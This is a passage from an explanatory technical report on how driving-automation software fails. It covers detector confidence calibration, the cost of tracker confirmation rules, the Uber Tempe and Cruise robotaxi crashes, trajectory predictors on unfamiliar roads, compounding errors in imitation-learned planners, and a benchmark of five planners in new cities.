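The tests took place on sunny afternoons on the roof of a car park, at 5 miles an hour. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign. At 25 miles an hour it takes less than 5, which leaves fewer chances to detect the sign, so hiding attacks might work better on a real street. The researchers recorded whether the sign appeared on the driver's display, not whether the car braked. Their results are good evidence that success against an academic model does not predict success against a product, but weaker evidence about how safe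 the products are.

### What a confidence score means

Many detectors turn their raw scores into confidence values with a formula called softmax. If $z_k$ is the raw score for class $k$, the confidence in that class is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. For raw scores of 2 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "car", softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Tripling the raw scores keeps the ranking the same but raises "pedestrian" to 0.95. The formula does not ensure that answers scored 0.95 are right 95% of the time.

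Training tends to push confidence values up, because the usual error measure for classifiers keeps falling as the raw score of the correct class rises further above the others, even when that class already ranks first. Willers and colleagues report that networks trained this way tend to be overconfident. They also cite a proof that networks built from rectified linear units, a common type, can produce arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. Such a network is linear within each region of its input space, so the gaps between the raw scores can grow in proportion to the distance as an input moves further out, which has the same effect as tripling the scores above.

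Softmax also has no value for "none of these". If a bear is in front of the car, the network divides 100 per cent among pedestrian, cyclist and car, unless the developers have provided a class for everything else. According to Abrecht and colleagues, softmax values are not probabilities of being right because they assume a fixed set of classes.

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches its record, for instance if 80 per cent of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort the boxes into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of boxes:

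$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here is an imagined test with 1,000 boxes:

| Boxes in the bin | Average confidence | Correct boxes | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

The ECE is 0.10, so confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average. In this example the detector is overconfident in every bin, and most overconfident where its confidence is lowest.

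A detector can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be dangerous. If boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are right 95 per cent of the time by day and 65 per cent at night, and half of them come from each, their average accuracy is 80 per cent, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. ECE also excludes any pedestrian for whom the detector outputs no box.

Developers can reduce overconfidence after training by dividing all the raw scores by one constant, chosen on separate data. This does not change the ranking of the classes, so a detector that mistook a person for something else will still do so. Abrecht and colleagues add that calibration gets worse on data from outside the training distribution. A constant that works in clear weather may be wrong in fog, where reliable scores matter most.

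### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

A low confidence score can come from two kinds of uncertainty, which call for different responses. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from the input. If motion blur has smeared a distant figure across a few pixels, more training won't reveal whether it is a person or a post. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned, such as when it has seen few wheelchair users, and more examples would reduce it. Slowing down and getting a better view helps the car identify the blurred figure but may not help with the wheelchair user, who can already be close and in plain sight.

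According to Abrecht and colleagues, a single network can estimate its data uncertainty if developers train it with a suitable error measure, but estimating model uncertainty requires additional steps. One method runs the network several times with different parts switched off at random and measures how much the outputs vary. If they vary widely, the training data probably did not determine the answer. However, the network will still appear certain if it makes the same error on every run.

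If the software weights each sensor by its stated confidence, an overconfident camera can outvote a lidar that has measured the pedestrian correctly.

### How a tracker follows an object

*Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (Adžemović, 2025) surveys trackers for single-camera video in driving and other fields, such as sport and surveillance. Most still use tracking-by-detection, which keeps the detector and the tracker separate. SORT, an influential early version, combined a neural detector with two classical algorithms, one for motion and one for matching. A tracker of this type takes the following steps for each new frame.

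1. It moves every existing track forward to where the object should now be. A pedestrian 1.00 metre into the road, walking at 1.5 metres per second, should be at 1.15 metres a tenth of a second later.
2. It compares these predicted positions with the new boxes and gives each possible pair a cost, based for example on how little the two overlap. The Hungarian algorithm finds the set of pairs with the lowest total cost, and the tracker rejects pairs that are too far apart. This step is called association.
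3. It corrects each matched track. If $\hat{x}$ is the predicted position and $z$ the detected one, the new estimate is $\hat{x} + K(z - \hat{x})$, where $K$ lies between 0 and 1. With a detection at 1.25 metres and $K = 0.4$, the pedestrian's new position is 1.19 metres. The Kalman filter, the classical method for this step, chooses $K$ from the expected errors of the prediction and the detector, and corrects the speed in the same way.
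4. It starts a tentative track for each box without a match, and usually confirms the track only after several detections.
5. It keeps tracks that found no box for a while, moving them along on prediction alone, and deletes them after a set number of misses.

Engineers can allow for an unsteady detector's noisy boxes with a small $K$, but the tracker then reacts slowly when a pedestrian suddenly stops or turns. A larger $K$ makes the tracker follow the noise.

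### The cost of waiting for three detections

The rule for confirming tracks is meant to suppress false alarms. Suppose the detector outputs a false pedestrian at a given spot in 1 per cent of frames, independently each time. At ten frames a second, a car that reacted to single detections would have 360 false alarms an hour. If it waited for three consecutive detections, the chance of a false alarm at any given frame would be one in a million, or about one false alarm every 28 hours.

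Real pedestrians pay for this with a delay. If the detector finds a person in each frame with probability $p$, again independently, the average number of frames until three consecutive detections is

$$\frac{1-p^3}{p^3(1-p)}$$

At ten frames a second and 50 km/h, the car covers 1.39 metres per frame:

| Detection rate per frame | Average frames to confirm | Metres travelled | Tracks still unconfirmed after five frames |
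|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 6% |
| 0.90 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 13% |
| 0.70 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 45% |
| 0.50 | 14.0 | 19.4 | 75% |

In the example of the pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, the car had 8 metres to spare before it had to brake. At a detection rate of 0.95, the car travels a little over half that distance, on average, before the tracker confirms the pedestrian's track. At 0.7, it travels more than 8 metres, although the detector finds the person in most frames.

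The rule for deleting tracks has a similar effect. If the tracker deletes a track after three consecutive misses, a track lasts about 14 minutes on average at a detection rate of 0.95 but only 5 seconds at 0.7. After each deletion, the tracker has to establish a new track for the person from the beginning.

These figures hold only if misses are independent, but real misses cluster. A detector can miss a person in a dark coat, for example, for as long as they are in view. In the extreme case, a detector with a rate of 0.7 finds the same seven pedestrians out of ten in every frame and never finds the other three. Seven tracks then start after three frames, sooner than in the table, and the other three never start. A tracker that tolerates more missed frames helps when detections flicker, but it cannot track a person who is never detected.

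Some trackers reduce the delay by using low-scoring boxes. ByteTrack, a widely used design from 2022, first matches high-scoring boxes to tracks, then tries to match low-scoring boxes to the tracks still unmatched. This would keep the half-hidden pedestrian with scores around 0.5 on an existing track, but it does not help start a new one.

### Occlusion and switched identities

When one object hides another, the tracker has to predict the hidden object's position. If its speed estimate is wrong by half a metre per second, the predicted position is a metre off after two seconds, and the tracker may treat the reappearing object as new. If two pedestrians meet behind a parked car and both turn back, the tracker may give each of them the other's track, which Adžemović calls an identity switch. The speeds and directions attached to the boxes can be wrong even when all the boxes are correct.

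The most common score for trackers hardly registers such errors. Multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA) subtracts false boxes, missed boxes and identity switches, as a share of all true boxes, from 1:

$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{false boxes} + \text{misses} + \text{switches}}{\text{true boxes}}$$

If a detector finds a pedestrian correctly in all 100 frames but the tracker assigns a new identity halfway through, MOTA is 0.99, because the switch counts as one error in 100. IDF1 is 0.5, because it matches whole tracks instead of single boxes and so counts only half the boxes as correctly identified. A safety engineer would want the IDF1 score, because the new track starts without a history from which to estimate speed. If each detected position is wrong by about 10 centimetres, a speed calculated from two frames a tenth of a second apart can easily be wrong by more than 1 metre per second,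 which is nearly walking pace.

Learned trackers try to do better by comparing appearance as well as position, or by learning the whole task. MOTR and TrackFormer, for example, learn detection and association together and need fewer hand-written rules. Adžemović found that hand-written association worked best in dense crowds where people moved in straight lines, while learned association did better when the motion was complex. A busy junction has both kinds of motion, because some people walk steadily across and others hesitate and turn back. The survey's comparison does not establish which method is safer there.

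Long occlusion remains difficult even for trackers that store appearance features. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) describes a tracker for drone video that combines learned appearance features with motion prediction. In five examples, it kept the identities of four vehicles that passed behind a tree, a van, a traffic-light board and a toll-station roof, but gave a new identity to a fifth that had been out of sight for 50 frames. It had the best overall MOTA and IDF1 of the six trackers compared, though these were only 21.6 and 37.9 out of 100. ByteTrack and another tracker that used only motion and overlap switched identities less often and ran faster, but their overall scores were lower. Drone footage shows small vehicles from above, so these scores do not apply to a car's cameras. A car's tracker probably also risks losing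 identities after a long occlusion, because motion predictions drift in the same way from any viewpoint.

Abrecht and colleagues warn that flicker makes tracking and sensor fusion harder, but they give no flicker rates. The two crashes show in much more detail what can happen when a car loses an object's history.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software recorded as the car approached at about 70 km/h.

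| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
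| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors first detected the pedestrian about 110 metres away, which left plenty of room to stop. The perception software failed to label her consistently, presumably because of an error by a learned classifier, and never identified her as a pedestrian.

These errors were so harmful because of a rule that the engineers had written, which made the software ignore an object's earlier positions when predicting its path each time the object's label changed. The woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but after each relabelling the software treated her as a new object with no history. Even when a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the prediction was still wrong, because the software assumed that a vehicle or a bicycle would follow its lane. It also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a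 crosswalk. The situation was foreseeable, since Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its test drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks.

Other design choices also limited the car's response. When the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, because the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision and it was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, which removed a backup.

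The limit on how quickly braking could build up probably did more harm than the one-second delay. The software capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within those limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 56 km/h. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, four times the old rate, it would have been about 37 km/h. Recognising her path a few seconds earlier would have made far more difference than either change.

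The NTSB found that the operator's inattention was the probable cause. She had looked down towards her phone 23 times in the last three minutes, and looked up about a second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. They also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its weak supervision of operators. The company had recently reduced the number of people in each car from two to one.

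After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. In Uber's own simulation, a version from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres, braked more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her. This shows that the sensor data were good enough to avoid her, but not how much of the improvement came from keeping the history, because the new version also labelled her correctly and had several other changes.

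### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from reports Cruise commissioned, including a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

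The robotaxi had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. About 4.8 seconds before it hit her, it predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for collisions between other road users. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi dropped her track 2.0 seconds before impact, then classified and tracked her only intermittently. She came off the Nissan and entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, 6.6 metres ahead. According to Exponent's analysis, the robotaxi would not have hit her if it had braked at that moment. It sent its braking command about half a second later, and had slowed by less than 1 km/h when it hit her.

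The Cruise car braked then because it had detected occupied space ahead, a simpler check that worked even though the system had failed to classify the pedestrian as a person. Koopman argues that the system should not have "forgotten" her when the detector lost her after the Nissan hit her in the next lane. Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect a car to track someone through such an impact. They may be right about the detector, since a person on a car's bonnet is a rare sight, but the car did not need to track her perfectly to slow down after detecting the collision.

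The lost track also contributed to the dragging. To choose a response to a collision, the software first determined where the impact had occurred, partly from the tracking data just before it. The front bumper had struck the woman, but the car's own body largely hid her from the lidar, and the software identified a side impact. The programmed response to a side impact was to pull over, and the robotaxi began to move a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. One of its cameras had her legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The robotaxi stopped before it had finished pulling over only because a wheel was slipping.

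Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the intermittent classification and the automatic move-off were functional insufficiencies under ISO 21448. The intermittent classification was a perception error. Letting the car move off without waiting for a remote assistant to look at the scene was a design choice. The car was already moving when the assistants connected, within about 5 seconds of the impact. The sequence started with human behaviour, because the Nissan's driver did not brake before hitting the woman and then fled.

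Cruise's conduct afterward made the crash harder for others to learn from. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Cruise's representatives did not mention the dragging and relied on a video to show it, but internet problems interrupted the video in several meetings.

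Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers the driverless software of 950 vehicles. It places the defect in the collision detection subsystem and describes a risk to pedestrians lying on the ground in front of the car. This description may be too narrow, because Koopman interprets the evidence to mean that the woman was at least partly on the robotaxi's bonnet before it ran over her. Cruise writes that with the updated software the car would have stayed where it first stopped. The recall does not cover the two seconds before the impact, when the car lost track of her.

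## Prediction and planning learned from human driving

In the Tempe crash, hand-written rules mispredicted the pedestrian's path. Most newer predictors are networks that learn from recorded traffic, and many planners learn from recordings of human drivers. These learned predictors and planners can fail even when the perception system gives every road user an accurate bounding box and an unbroken track.

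### What a trajectory predictor outputs

A trajectory predictor computes

$$z = g(h, S, a)$$

where $h$ is the recent path of one road user, $S$ is the map of the lanes, $a$ describes the other road users nearby, and $z$ is the future path. In Argoverse, a common dataset, $h$ covers two seconds and $z$ the next three.

A driver approaching a junction may turn or go straight, so most predictors output several paths with a probability for each. Researchers usually score only the closest path, often out of six, by its average distance from the true path (minADE) and its distance at the final moment (minFDE). This scoring is generous because the planner has to commit before anyone knows which path is right. If five paths take a pedestrian across the road and the sixth stops at the kerb, the predictor scores well whether the pedestrian crosses or stops.

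Many large prediction errors occur in ordinary driving. *DONUT* (2025) examines 100 scenes in which even its predictor's closest path ended more than 5 metres from the true endpoint. Of these predictions, 27 per cent were too slow, 19 per cent were too fast and 19 per cent missed a turn. Another 27 per cent involved rare events, such as a vehicle leaving the road. Some errors are probably unavoidable. *GoIRL* (2025) describes a predictor that failed to anticipate a lane change when nothing in the scene indicated one.

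### Roads that bend

Until 2021, the best predictors almost never placed a vehicle off the road in benchmark tests. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, tested whether this would hold on other roads. They took Argoverse scenes from Pittsburgh and Miami and shifted the map sideways, starting 5 metres ahead of the vehicle, to create a single turn, two opposite turns or a series of ripples. A human driver had to be able to follow the new road, so they reduced the vehicle's speed wherever it exceeded

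$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g R}$$

Here $R$ is the radius of the tightest curve, $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, set to 0.7. With this value, the maximum speed on a curve with a radius of 20 metres is about 42 km/h.

| Predictor | Original scenes with a predicted point off the road | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 82% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
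| Rule-based lane follower | 0% | 0% |

For each scene and each predictor, the researchers searched for the bend that pushed the most predicted points off the road. The 66 per cent is therefore the share of scenes in which some bend sent LaneGCN's predictions off the road, and none of these figures is a failure rate in traffic. With only the gentlest bends, LaneGCN's share was 8 per cent. The researchers also found real streets in New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico where LaneGCN's predictions left the road, but gave no rate for them. The rule-based predictor follows the centre of the lane, so its rate of zero mainly confirms that a car could drive the altered roads.

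Bahari and colleagues suspect that the networks hardly needed the map during training. In most recordings, a vehicle's last two seconds of motion are a good guide to its next three, so a network can do well by extending the past path. On the altered roads, the bend starts just ahead of the vehicle, and the past path contains almost no sign of it. Training LaneGCN further on altered scenes reduced its off-road share from 66 to 46 per cent without reducing its accuracy on the original scenes. This improvement covers only the kinds of bend that the researchers had thought of.

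### Newer predictors in unfamiliar scenes

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, tested four more recent designs on about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's motion dataset. They held back a different group of scenes in each of three tests. The first group had the most road users whom human annotators had judged irrelevant to the car, and the researchers deleted these bystanders before testing. The second had the highest scores for safety relevance, for instance because several vehicles were about to cross the car's path. The third had unusual road layouts. This table shows how much the final-position error (minFDE) rose from familiar scenes to the held-back ones:

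| Predictor | Random split | Bystanders deleted | Safety-relevant scenes | Unusual layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | −1% | +27% | +21% | +37% |
| SceneTransformer | +1% | +23% | +8% | +17% |
| Wayformer | +1% | +21% | +11% | +8% |
| MTR | 0% | +21% | +11% | +8% |

Some of the increase may come from harder scenes rather than unfamiliar ones. Separating the two effects would require training a predictor on a random sample of all scenes and testing it on the same held-back groups. The unusual layouts were mostly long, straight roads. These are simpler than the training scenes, but traffic moves faster on them, so the same percentage error in speed produces a larger error in metres.

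Accuracy in metres was also a poor guide to safety. Navarro and colleagues counted the scenes in which a predicted path came within 25 centimetres of another road user's real path. On the random split, this happened in 6.1 per cent of test scenes with Wayformer, the most accurate predictor. The rate was only 4.6 per cent for a basic network that received no map or information about other road users, although its final error was more than four times as large. In the safety-relevant scenes, Wayformer's rate rose from 5.2 to 6.6 per cent.

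A predictor can become less accurate when it is moved to another dataset. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared two predictors, FMAE and QCNet, that had similar results on their own dataset. On a second dataset, the average error of the single predicted path rose by 76 per cent for FMAE and 46 per cent for QCNet. The error did not rise for a version of QCNet that represents paths as polynomials, which are smooth curves with few parameters.

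*A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows a busy junction from an unfamiliar dataset where the paths predicted by two rival models, Wayformer and MTR, run into other vehicles. The developers chose this scene to illustrate the strengths of their own model, and they report that both rivals did fairly well on the dataset overall.

### How a planner's small errors compound

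Human drivers rarely drift out of the lane or brake too late, so recordings of human driving contain few examples of these situations. A planner trained on those recordings is more likely to make another error once it has drifted or braked late.

Suppose the planner makes $T$ decisions in a row and, in situations that the human driver reached, departs from the human's choice with probability $e$. If these mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the expected number of mistakes would be $eT$.

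Now suppose that after the first mistake the car never returns to familiar situations, and every later decision is wrong too. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $e$. It then costs $T-t+1$, counting itself and all the remaining steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,(T-t+1) = e\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le eT^2$$

Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the extra cost of imitation can't exceed $eT^2$. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result and notes that in some problems the cost does grow with the square of $T$.

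At ten decisions a second, $T = 100$ is ten seconds of driving. If $e = 0.001$, then $eT$ is 0.1, $eT^2$ is 10, and the sum above is about 5. Doubling the time to 20 seconds doubles $eT$ to 0.2 but quadruples $eT^2$ to 40.

The average combines two different outcomes. The planner has a 90.5 per cent chance of making all 100 decisions without a mistake ($0.999^{100}$). In the other 9.5 per cent of drives, it gets about half of its decisions wrong on average, because the first mistake can come at any point.

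The bound describes the worst case because it assumes that the planner never recovers from a mistake. A planner can often recover from a small one. Human drivers often drift 10 centimetres to the right of the lane's centre and correct it, so their recordings cover that situation. Ross and colleagues therefore give a second bound, $uTe'$. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and $e'$ is the planner's error rate in the situations that its own driving leads to. If $u$ is 5 and $e'$ is 0.001, the extra cost over 100 decisions is at most 0.5. However, a test on human recordings measures $e$ and not $e'$, and $u$ is large for a mistake such as hitting a parked car. The first bound also becomes useless on longer drives. After 1,000 decisions $eT^2$ is 1,000, which is the cost of getting every decision wrong.

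Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that plain imitation can achieve growth proportional to $T$ if training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a network for giving the expert's action a low probability. Their proof assumes that the network can reproduce the expert exactly, that the same network makes every decision, and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Human drivers do not meet this last assumption, and Foster and colleagues show that growth with the square of $T$ can be unavoidable for experts whose actions vary.

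Steering raises a further difficulty because angles are continuous. A network almost never outputs exactly the human's angle, so if every difference counts as a mistake, $e$ is close to 1 and the bound gives no useful limit. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) measured the size of errors instead of counting them. They proved that in some control problems the error of a simple, smooth imitator grows exponentially with $T$, even though the system is stable and disturbances die out by themselves. As a rough illustration, suppose that a planner's responses enlarge each deviation by 5 per cent per step. A deviation of 1 centimetre then grows to 1.3 metres after 100 steps. If the responses instead shrink each deviation by 5 per cent per step, the total deviation never exceeds 20 centimetres, even with a new error of 1 centimetre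 at every step.

This result is also a worst case and does not show that cars behave this way. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grew less in simulation when the system planned several actions at once, or when it used a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually removing random noise. They also proved that ordinary imitation works if the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. A company could therefore gain more from recording varied corrections than from more hours of steady driving.

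### DAgger and the missing expert

Ross and colleagues proposed a direct remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Developers train a first planner on the expert's driving.
2. They let this planner drive, sometimes with the expert taking over for part of the time, and record the situations it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken.
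4. Developers add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train the next planner on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the planner that does best in validation.

If the planner tends to drift towards the kerb, the second round contains many situations near the kerb, each paired with the steering angle that leads back. Training then reduces the error rate $e'$ in the situations that the planner reaches. With enough rounds, the extra cost grows in proportion to $uT$. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game, with a human as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert, and it beat the earlier methods in both.

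Step 3 is the obstacle when using recorded driving. A recording shows what the driver did from the car's actual position, but not what they would have done half a metre to the left. The driver is usually no longer available when developers train the planner. Bringing drivers back would be expensive, and the most useful situations are often dangerous. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) points out that developers may not be able to put a human driver into the situations that a half-trained planner gets into.

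In a simulator, a program with access to the exact position of every object can act as the expert, but the planner then imitates a program instead of a person. An easier alternative is to shift the car's position in the recordings and calculate a path back, which teaches the planner some recovery without consulting an expert.

### A planner that stays stopped because it is stopped

Imitation can also go wrong when a planner links the human's actions to the wrong cues. De Haan and colleagues describe a network that receives a camera image of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network can learn to brake when the light is on. It scores well even on recordings it has not trained on, because the light predicts braking there too. On the road, however, the light stays off until the network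 brakes, so a network that brakes only when the light is on will not brake. This error, in which the network treats an effect of the human's action as its cause, is called causal confusion.

More information can therefore make a planner drive worse even when it improves open-loop scores, which is one reason those scores can mislead. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game GTA V that compared two versions of an imitation planner, one of which also received the car's past path. That version predicted the human's actions better in held-out recordings but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other. Both averages varied a lot, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in several simple control tasks when they added the previous action to the input.

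In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) describe the "inertia problem", in which a planner can learn to stay stopped because the car is already stopped. Their planner received a camera image and the car's current speed. Imagine a recording in which the car waits at a red light for 30 seconds, at ten frames a second. In 299 of the 300 frames, the driver's next action is to stay still, so a network that ignores the traffic light and learns "if the speed is zero, do not accelerate" is right 99.7 per cent of the time. When the light turns green, the speed is still zero, so the network does not accelerate and the speed stays at zero.

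The researchers tested the driving model in CARLA, a driving simulator, and counted the drives that failed because the car stood still with no throttle applied. The share of such failures rose with more training data. Most of their best results came from training on 10 hours of driving, although they had 100. All of the data came from one simulated town, so additional hours contained more of the same waiting and little new. Recordings from many cities might not have this effect.

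As a partial remedy, the team also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, which pushes it to use visual evidence about whether the car should be moving, such as the traffic light or the free space ahead. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the share of successful drives rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets, from 54 to 56 per cent in regular traffic and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic. Some cars still got stuck. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that a separate training signal for stopping and starting further reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A vehicle pulling away in front sometimes freed a stuck car by changing the image.

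Codevilla's planners also failed in different ways depending on the random numbers used in training. Of two networks that had the same design and data and differed only in these numbers, one hit other vehicles more often, while the other kept stopping for no good reason. A test of one trained network is therefore weak evidence about the method that produced it.

De Haan's team proposed training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then finding the subset with which it drives best, either by letting it drive or by asking an expert about a few situations. This method needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger, but it still can't find the right subset from recordings alone.

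### Five planners in five new cities

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, July 2026), by a team at Mercedes-Benz and two German universities, tested five planners built on nuPlan, a widely used dataset and simulator with driving from the United States and Singapore. The team converted drone recordings into 1,182 scenarios and ran the planners on them without retraining. The scenarios come from the German cities of Sindelfingen (490), Stuttgart (206), Munich (205) and Berlin (101), and from San Francisco (180). Each has 3 seconds of history and 15 seconds of driving, and many have far more pedestrians and cyclists than those in nuPlan.

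The planners received the positions of all objects directly, so detection errors did not affect them. Simulations built from a car's recordings are missing objects that were hidden from that car, and the drone's view also reduces this problem.

PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that won a nuPlan competition. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner learn by imitation, and PLUTO adds a layer of rules to an imitation planner. *CaRL* (2025) introduced a planner of the same name that uses reinforcement learning, with rewards for progress, safety and comfort. In the following results, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does, and scores run from 0 to 100.

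| Planner | nuPlan | All new cities | Sindelfingen | Munich | Stuttgart | Berlin | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 48.1 | 27.2 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 54.6 | 77.8 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 34.0 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 40.6 | 44.1 | 40.3 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 36.7 | 11.9 | 45.6 | 55.4 | 62.0 | 59.5 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49.2 | 21.5 | 31.6 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 57.6 | 72.7 | 73.3 | 86.5 |
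| Recorded human driver | 96.4 | 90.7 | 88.4 | 90.0 | 97.0 | 85.0 | 94.0 |

On nuPlan, four of the five planners score within about 4 points of each other. In the new cities, the best leads the worst by almost 39 points. Canevaro and colleagues report that imitation planners lost up to 76 per cent of their score, the figure for Diffusion Planner in Munich, but their table shows that PLUTO lost 87 per cent in Sindelfingen. CaRL lost 23 per cent overall and 39 per cent in Munich.

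The researchers relaxed several of nuPlan's limits for the new cities because the recorded human drivers scored only about 65 under the standard ones, losing points mostly for manoeuvres that were safe. A car could stray up to 3 metres outside the drivable area before it counted as a violation, instead of 0.3 metres. The minimum time to collision fell from 1 second to 0.5, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 7 metres. Harder braking and acceleration were also allowed. These changes are reasonable for crowded streets, but they make the scores in the new cities lenient. With the same limits in both places, the planners' scores would probably have fallen further in the new cities.

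The team also ran a reactive version, in which a simple car-following model moves the other vehicles so that they respond to the planner.

| Planner | Score, reactive | No at-fault collision, recorded traffic | No at-fault collision, reactive | Progress, recorded traffic | Progress, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 50.0 | 89.3% | 90.1% | 50% | 53% |
| PlanTF | 49.4 | 86.0% | 83.8% | 36% | 59% |
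| PLUTO | 63.0 | 89.0% | 89.3% | 39% | 61% |
| Diffusion Planner | 49.4 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 49% | 74% |
| CaRL | 70.3 | 89.3% | 84.4% | 83% | 84% |

Progress is the distance driven along the route relative to the human driver's. PDM-Closed had the fewest collisions in reactive traffic and tied with CaRL in recorded traffic, where each caused a collision in about one scenario in nine. But PDM-Closed covered only about half the human's distance, so it had fewer chances to hit anything. Dividing the collision rates by progress roughly corrects for this. After the correction, the two are about equal in reactive traffic, and CaRL has about 40 per cent fewer collisions in recorded traffic.

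The results with reactive vehicles call for some caution because the simulated drivers evidently do not behave much like real ones. When the researchers replayed the human's own drive among them, it was counted as causing a collision in 22 per cent of scenarios, although none had occurred in the original recordings.

### Noise in the controls

In a second set of tests, Canevaro and colleagues disturbed the planners' acceleration and steering commands. One kind of noise was independent from step to step, like a jittery actuator. The other drifted, so that an error persisted for about half a second, more like a crosswind. These are the scores with recorded traffic and the strongest noise:

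| Planner | nuPlan, no noise | Independent noise | Drifting noise | New cities, no noise | Drifting noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 40.9 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 23.1 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 | 29.8 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 37.5 | 30.0 |
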